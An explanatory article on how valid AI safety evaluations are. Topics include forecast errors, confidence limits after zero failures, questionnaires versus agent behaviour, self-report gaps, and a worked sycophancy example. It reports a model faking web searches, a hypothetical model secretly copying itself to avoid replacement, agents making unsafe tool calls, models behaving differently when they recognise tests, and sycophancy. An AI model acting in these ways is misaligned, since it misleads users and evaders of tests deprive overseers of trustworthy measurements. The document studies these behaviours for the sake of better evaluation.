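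The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, not from the use of older conversations. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

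The same GPT-5 graders scored both the forecasts and the real conversations, so a kind of deception they consistently miss would not show up as a forecasting error. Human reviewers should therefore label a sample of the real conversations.

Outside evaluators rarely have access to a company's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. This version was right 64 per cent of the time about which of two models would do better. Its predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

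*Beyond Simulations* (2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with a mental-health AI system alongside results on published safety benchmarks. It concluded that simulated test sets may not accurately measure the safety of deployed systems, or may become too easy for mature ones. The benchmarks tested models without a product's other safety layers, so results from real use could differ even if the benchmarks measured the models accurately.

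Incident reports are harder to use. A report can prove that a test missed something, but a failure rate can't be calculated from reports because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

### How much zero failures can show

If a model fails at a rate p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

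p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. At that rate, a product with a million conversations a day would have 10,000 failures daily. If three test sets of 100 items each produce no failures, the rate could be as high as about 3 per cent based on any one set, or 1 per cent based on all three. Their agreement is therefore no stronger evidence than a single set of 300 items with no failures.

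The limit is higher if the trials aren't independent or the judge misses failures.

| No failures observed in 300 trials | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| Independent trials, perfect judge | 1.0% |
| Independent trials, judge catches half of all failures | 2.0% |
| 30 scenarios with ten variations each, correlated at 0.3 | about 3.6% |

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent trials. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports one direct count of 8 failures in 100,000 runs. At that rate, a batch of 512 runs would have a 4 per cent chance of containing a failure. Williams and colleagues point out that simulating a million conversations is unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

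One proposal is to sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for their true share of all conversations. This helps only if the rest are known to be safe. Suppose 1 per cent of conversations are risky, and the team finds no failures in 300 risky conversations or in 300 others. The risky ones can add at most about 0.01 percentage points to the overall failure rate, but the others could still add nearly 1 percentage point.

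More efficient methods concentrate on replies that seem to be heading towards a failure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal activity to identify such replies while they are still incomplete, then samples more continuations of them while keeping track of their true probability. This requires access to the model's internals. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead extrapolates from a small number of test queries to the worst query in a large deployment. For forecasts covering 10,000 queries, its average error on a log scale fell from 2.15 with 100 test queries to 1.29 with 1,000.

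*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that such estimates can miss real failures or waste auditors' time on false alarms. None of these methods helps with prompts the evaluator never considered.

### Can questionnaires stand in for behaviour?

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask a model what it would do. One test in the TrustLLM benchmark casts the model as a babysitter who can either expose a child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe and entertained. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that answers to such questions are not valid evidence about AI agents, which are language models with scaffolds that let them act through tools.

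The paper argues that using questionnaires to assess something as broad as safety relies on two assumptions. Scaffold-generalization is the assumption that a model's answers carry over to its behaviour inside a scaffold. Situation-generalization is the assumption that its behaviour generalizes across the relevant real situations. The paper concentrates on scaffold-generalization, which the authors consider neglected and probably false.

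In their example, a questionnaire tells a model that a new version will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent would have to notice this news in an email that arrives among others about lunch plans and a fire-safety policy. Nobody would list its options or point out the moral issue. Copying itself would take many steps, some harmless on their own, and the agent would adjust its plan as results came in. The scaffold would also give it a memory and prompt it to plan. The agent's inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing would therefore all differ from those of a model answering the questionnaire.

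Their evidence includes models that change their answers after trivial rewording, and models that refuse harmful requests in chat but carry them out as agents. It also includes a scaffold that raised success on a number puzzle from about 7 to 74 per cent, though this concerns what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. They describe the evidence as preliminary and the assumption as an open empirical question.

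Later experiments support part of their case. Gupta and Saha (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five models the same requests with and without tools. Each model made unsafe tool calls for between 10 and 52 per cent of the harmful requests it refused in chat. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) reports that the refusal rate for one set of harmful requests fell from 58 per cent in a chatbot format to 3 per cent in an agent format. These experiments compared refusals of direct requests, not answers about hypothetical situations. But if actual refusals don't carry over to agents, there is little reason to expect that hypothetical ones will.

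A defender of questionnaires can reply that answers only have to predict behaviour, not resemble it. Filling in a form about extraversion is nothing like going to a party, but psychologists can check whether the form predicts who talks to strangers. Even if every model behaves worse as an agent, the models with the worst answers might also behave worst as agents, and an evaluator could then use the answers to rank them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that questionnaires may be valid for narrow risks in chat, and they would welcome one shown to be valid for agents, but they put the burden of proof on whoever uses it.

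Some evidence favours the defender. Anthropic's advice dataset contained only conversations, but training on it improved Claude's conduct in dilemmas where it acted through tools. At least some tendencies therefore carry over from conversation to action.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) tested whether models' self-reports change when their behaviour does. The researchers trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made the models more harmful in general, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. Across 15 versions, the harmfulness of a model's replies correlated at 0.90 with the intentions it chose in hypothetical scenarios and at 0.79 with its ratings of its own harmfulness.

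The averages for the trivia models show a weakness. All the scores run from 0 to 1.

| | After wrong answers | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of replies | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Harmful intentions chosen | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Self-rated harmfulness | 0.62 | 0.14 |

A team that relied on the questionnaires would have concluded that retraining had fixed most of the problem, even though the models' replies were still often harmful. Part of this gap may come from the harmfulness measure, which used the worst of ten replies to each prompt. The high correlations come partly from comparing ordinary models with drastically altered ones. Vaugrante and colleagues measured harm only in chat, so their results do not show whether the questionnaires would predict an agent's actions.

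### Self-reported traits and measured behaviour

Models' stated preferences can be very consistent without predicting much of their behaviour outside the test. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models chose between pairs of outcomes. A ranking fitted to some of the choices predicted 94 per cent of the others, but the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models appeared to give more weight to a partner's payoff and the environment in standard preference tests than in strategic games.

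Models' answers to personality questionnaires also often fail to match their behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models reported stable traits, but these matched their behaviour at close to chance level for small and medium-sized models, and only sporadically for leading ones. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that, for several traits, higher self-ratings generally went with less of the behaviour.

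Models' questionnaire answers may differ from their behaviour because researchers borrowed questionnaires meant for people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used one designed for language models and still found a gap between the models' answers and human ratings of their replies. The questions may also be too broad. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) therefore compares a general personality questionnaire with questions about specific behaviours. In people, answers to these specific questions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

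*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models know anything particular about themselves. The study measured how 12 models behaved under different conditions in nine evaluations, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer on a given subject when a user objects. The models then predicted their own rates. The average correlation between predictions and behaviour was 0.04 when models saw only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions.

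Asking the same detailed question about "capable AI agents in general" gave a correlation of 0.28, so the models' answers seem to reflect general knowledge about AI assistants. Asking a model about itself did clearly lower its predictions from a description on tests where a high rate is harmful, by 15 percentage points compared with asking about AI agents in general.

These results are compatible with those from the retrained GPT-4.1 models, because the two studies asked different questions. Blandfort and Pawar asked whether a model can predict which situations it will handle badly, while Vaugrante and colleagues compared different versions of a model. A questionnaire might detect a drastic change in a model and still be useless for finding where an ordinary model fails.

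If a team can't test a model in some situation, the measured behaviour of other models is often a better guide than the model's own account of its behaviour. The average behaviour of other models correlated with the target model's behaviour at 0.53. But on one test of whether agents follow company policy, where models differed widely, this correlation was −0.09, so a team would have had to test the agent itself.

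## A worked example: three agreeing test sets for sycophancy

A team will release its chat model only if the model is sycophantic in less than 10 per cent of the conversations that the team's definition covers. (The figures in this example are invented.) The team counts a reply as sycophantic if the model endorses a false claim that the user believes but rejects the same claim when the user states no opinion. One generator writes three test sets of 200 items each, using the same recipe, and one language model judges the replies. It flags 9, 13 and 14 replies in the three sets as sycophantic, which is 36 out of 600, or 6 per cent.

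### What the first interval covers

The three sets have rates of 4.5, 6.5 and 7 per cent. Chance typically moves the rate on 200 items by about 1.7 points, so the sets agree as closely as anyone could expect. The 95 per cent interval for the combined result is about 4 to 8 per cent. If the items are really 120 scenarios with five versions each, and versions of a scenario correlate at 0.3, the interval widens to about 4 to 9.5 per cent, which is still below the limit.

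Either interval allows only for chance in the replies and for which items this generator happened to write. It would be just as narrow if the judge missed half of the sycophantic replies. The team can publish this:

> Our judge flagged 6 per cent of replies as sycophantic (95 per cent interval 4 to 8) on 600 items from one generator. We have not tried other generators or checked the judge's labels against human labels.

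It can't yet say that the model is sycophantic 6 per cent of the time, or that it meets the release limit.

### Which component to change next

The true rate could be above 10 per cent for several reasons. The judge may miss mild cases, although it would have to miss at least 40 per cent of all sycophantic replies. The model may recognise the tests, or the generator may write users who are easy to resist. The team reads 30 items and finds that in every one the user states the false belief politely and only once. This gives the team a specific reason to change the generator first. It can change the judge later, because it can rescore stored replies at any time.

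A model from another developer writes 600 new items from the same definition. The same judge flags 90 replies, or 15 per cent (interval 12 to 18). The 9-point gap has an interval of about 5.6 to 12.4, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

It would be a mistake to count this as three sets against one, because the first three share a generator. Pooling the results is no better. It gives 10.5 per cent, but the team could move that figure to either side of the limit by running more items from one generator. For now, the team can say only this:

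The flagged rate was 6 per cent on one generator's items and 15 per cent on another's, with the same judge. We do not yet know why.

The team has no grounds yet for calling either figure the model's real rate.

### Harder items or off-topic items

A harder item fits the definition but makes it harder for the model to keep its answer, perhaps because the user claims to be a doctor. The judge flags an off-topic item for some other reason. Both raise the rate, so the team has to read the items to tell them apart. The team writes down what makes an item off-topic before anyone sees which items the judge flagged.

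As a first check, the team removes the user's stated belief from every item and runs each neutral version five times. If the model usually makes the same mistake anyway, the item tests its knowledge rather than sycophancy.

For the second check, two human reviewers read all 1,200 items in mixed order, without knowing which generator wrote them or how the model replied, and decide whether each one fits the definition. At a minute per item, this takes each reviewer 20 hours. Afterwards, they label replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. The item labels show whether the items test for sycophancy, and comparing the reply labels with the judge's verdicts shows whether the judge identifies it correctly.

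### If the second generator's items are off-topic

In the first version of the story, 210 of the second generator's items do not fit. In 125 of them, the user's claim is true or a matter of taste, such as which of two novels is better. In the other 85, the model makes the same mistake in the neutral version. These 210 items account for 66 of the 90 flagged replies. The remaining 390 items account for the other 24, a rate of 6.2 per cent.

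The team has to apply the same rules to the first generator's items, or it would only be deleting inconvenient failures. That removes 18 items and one flagged reply, which leaves 35 flagged replies out of 582, or 6.0 per cent. The team's original suspicion is also wrong. Users persist in 150 of the second generator's 390 valid items, and the judge flags 10 of those replies, about the same rate as elsewhere.

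The two generators now agree, but one judge scored both. The reviewers label all 59 flagged replies and a random 400 of the 913 others. They confirm 54 of the flagged replies and find 8 sycophantic ones among the 400, which suggests about 18 among the 913. The estimate rises from 6.1 to 7.4 per cent, with an interval of roughly 5.5 to 9.5. The team can now make a stronger claim:

> On valid items from two generators, we estimate that the model was sycophantic in about 7 per cent of replies (95 per cent interval 5.5 to 9.5), using human labels to correct the estimate. This is below our limit of 10 per cent for simulated conversations of this kind.

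The results still don't show that the model will give in to 7 per cent of mistaken users after release, because both generators produced fictional users and the model may have recognised the tests.

### If the items expose a real gap

In the other version, 570 of the second generator's items fit the definition. The judge flags 84 of the replies to these items, and the reviewers confirm 78, which is 13.7 per cent of the 570 (interval 11 to 17). Any sycophantic replies the judge missed would raise this figure.

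The reviewers notice that many users repeat their claim after the model corrects them. The model gives in on 64 of 330 items with a persistent user (19 per cent), but on only 14 of 240 where the user states the belief once (6 per cent). Persistent users might also raise different topics, so the team tests whether persistence itself causes the difference. It takes 200 of the first generator's items, adds two further user objections to each and changes nothing else. Confirmed sycophantic replies rise from 12 to 37.

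The first three sets were right about users who state a belief once, but they left out the others. Whether the model exceeds 10 per cent overall depends on how many users persist, and the break-even point is about 31 per cent. The team has no logs for an unreleased model, so the cautious choice is to apply the limit to persistent users separately and hold the release. It could publish this:

> When a simulated user repeated a false belief after a correction, the model endorsed it in at least 19 per cent of conversations (95 per cent interval 15 to 24). The model does not meet our limit for persistent users.

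Claiming that one in five persistent users will get their way in real use would overstate these results. The team also can't justify relying on the 6 per cent figure by quietly redefining sycophancy to exclude persistence.

If the team retrains the model on conversations with persistent users, it should retest with a third generator. When Anthropic trained a model on dilemmas like those in its test, the test score improved but the results of separate audits did not.

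### When to stop

The team can stop testing early if the model fails. A confirmed sycophancy rate above the limit on one sound test set is enough to hold the release, even if another set gives a lower rate.

Knowing when to stop is harder after a pass. The team should list the remaining explanations and ask which of them could still mean that the rate is above 10 per cent. In the off-topic version, the main one is that the model behaves better when a conversation looks like a test. Adding items from either generator would not address this, but making the conversations more realistic might. If the team can't do that, it should stop testing and state the limitation in its claim.

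The team should also decide at the start how many generators it will try, and it should report all of them. Otherwise it could keep commissioning new ones until one gives a low rate. For this kind of reason, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes preregistration as best practice. Under preregistration, evaluators document and approve their experiments, and even draft the report of results, before they start work on the model.

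The table extends the same reasoning to other kinds of agreement.

| What agrees | Claim it supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns of the same items | Chance in the replies hardly affects the score | The items, the judge and the setting |
| New sets from one generator, same judge | The judge will flag about this share of replies to similar items | The generator's habits, the judge |
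| Sets from different generators, same judge | The result does not depend on one writer | The judge, habits that generators share |
| Different judges on the same replies | The result does not depend on one judge | Errors that judges share |
| The judge and people who label blind | The score counts what the definition describes | Coverage and realism of the items |
| Different methods, which agree less with tests of other properties | The score reflects the intended property | The rate in real use |
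| Forecasts and rates after release | The test predicts behaviour in that use | Rare failures, other uses, later models |

### What the rules ask for on validity

Official rules require validity in general terms but give little detail on how to demonstrate it. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models using standardised protocols. Khan and Hadfield-Menell object that rules like this often don't specify what counts as valid evidence, so developers keep much of the choice over prompts, scorers and thresholds.

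The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further, because Appendix 3 of its safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Three agreeing sets from one generator help with reproducibility, but they provide almost no evidence of external validity, which is whether results carry over to real-world conditions. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may help with all three requirements. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may comply with the Act in other ways and that enforcement is due to start in August 2026.

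The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also provides for lighter-touch evaluations throughout a model's life, such as automated ones, that need not follow Appendix 3. It calls for the full assessment at least before a model goes on the market. The chapter covers only systemic risks from the most advanced models, so many sycophancy tests will fall outside it.

### Repetition and uncertainty

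In the United States, the main guidance on reporting is AI 800-2, a voluntary document on automated benchmark tests that NIST released as a draft in January 2026. NIST has not listed a final version among its later updates. A separate draft on how organisations can build their own evaluations followed in August, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that the first draft asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty, share details and data, and qualify their claims. The draft names two sources of variation, chance in the replies and the choice of items, and warns that an analysis may not account for others, such as prompt format. The sycophancy team's first interval covers only those two sources. The team could therefore follow the advice on intervals and still mislead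 readers if it did not also qualify its claims. Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026) reports that the draft tells organisations not to generalise results beyond their intended scope.

The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and use five per task in their own work. Repeated runs would show the sycophancy team whether the model fails on the same 36 items each time, which might be fixable, or on different ones. But they can't correct errors in the test itself. In τ-bench, a customer-service test for AI agents, the researchers found that grading errors distorted their measure of how well agents predict their own failures. When they used only tasks without known errors, almost every agent's score improved.

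### Judge disclosure

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to validate a judge against human judgements on a representative sample, keep the judge's logs, and record the scoring configuration and the version of the tested model. Its guidance mainly concerns capability tests and leaves out propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A sycophancy test is a propensity test, so the team would be applying the advice outside its intended scope.

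Khan and Hadfield-Menell want reports to include the judge model and its version, settings, prompt, rubric, scale, threshold and examples, along with evidence that the judge works and the rule for combining verdicts. They also ask for every protocol the evaluator considered. In the example, this list of protocols may matter most, because it would show whether the team tried four rubrics and reported the one that gave 6 per cent. They add that a judge may need recalibration as models change. A judge that recognises plain agreement could miss sycophancy in a newer model that hedges for two paragraphs before agreeing.

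### System cards and outside assessors

System cards disclose some of these limits, but not consistently. Anthropic withheld the Claude Haiku 4.5 results that were undermined by the model recognizing it was being tested. Its later card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gave little information about how the model's choices changed when it suspected a test. Readers can't correct the scores without knowing the direction and size of that effect.

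Outside assessors could fill some of the gaps. The EU code, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute (2025), requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, unless a model is already proven comparably safe or reasonable efforts to find evaluators fail. Evaluators should get adequate access, which can include access to a model's reasoning and to versions with the fewest safety measures. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful now that key AI companies have committed to giving outsiders access to their operations.

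Even an independent assessor would get about 6 per cent again by rerunning the first generator with the same judge. It would be more useful to write new items from the team's definition of sycophancy before seeing any of the team's prompts, and to have people label the replies.
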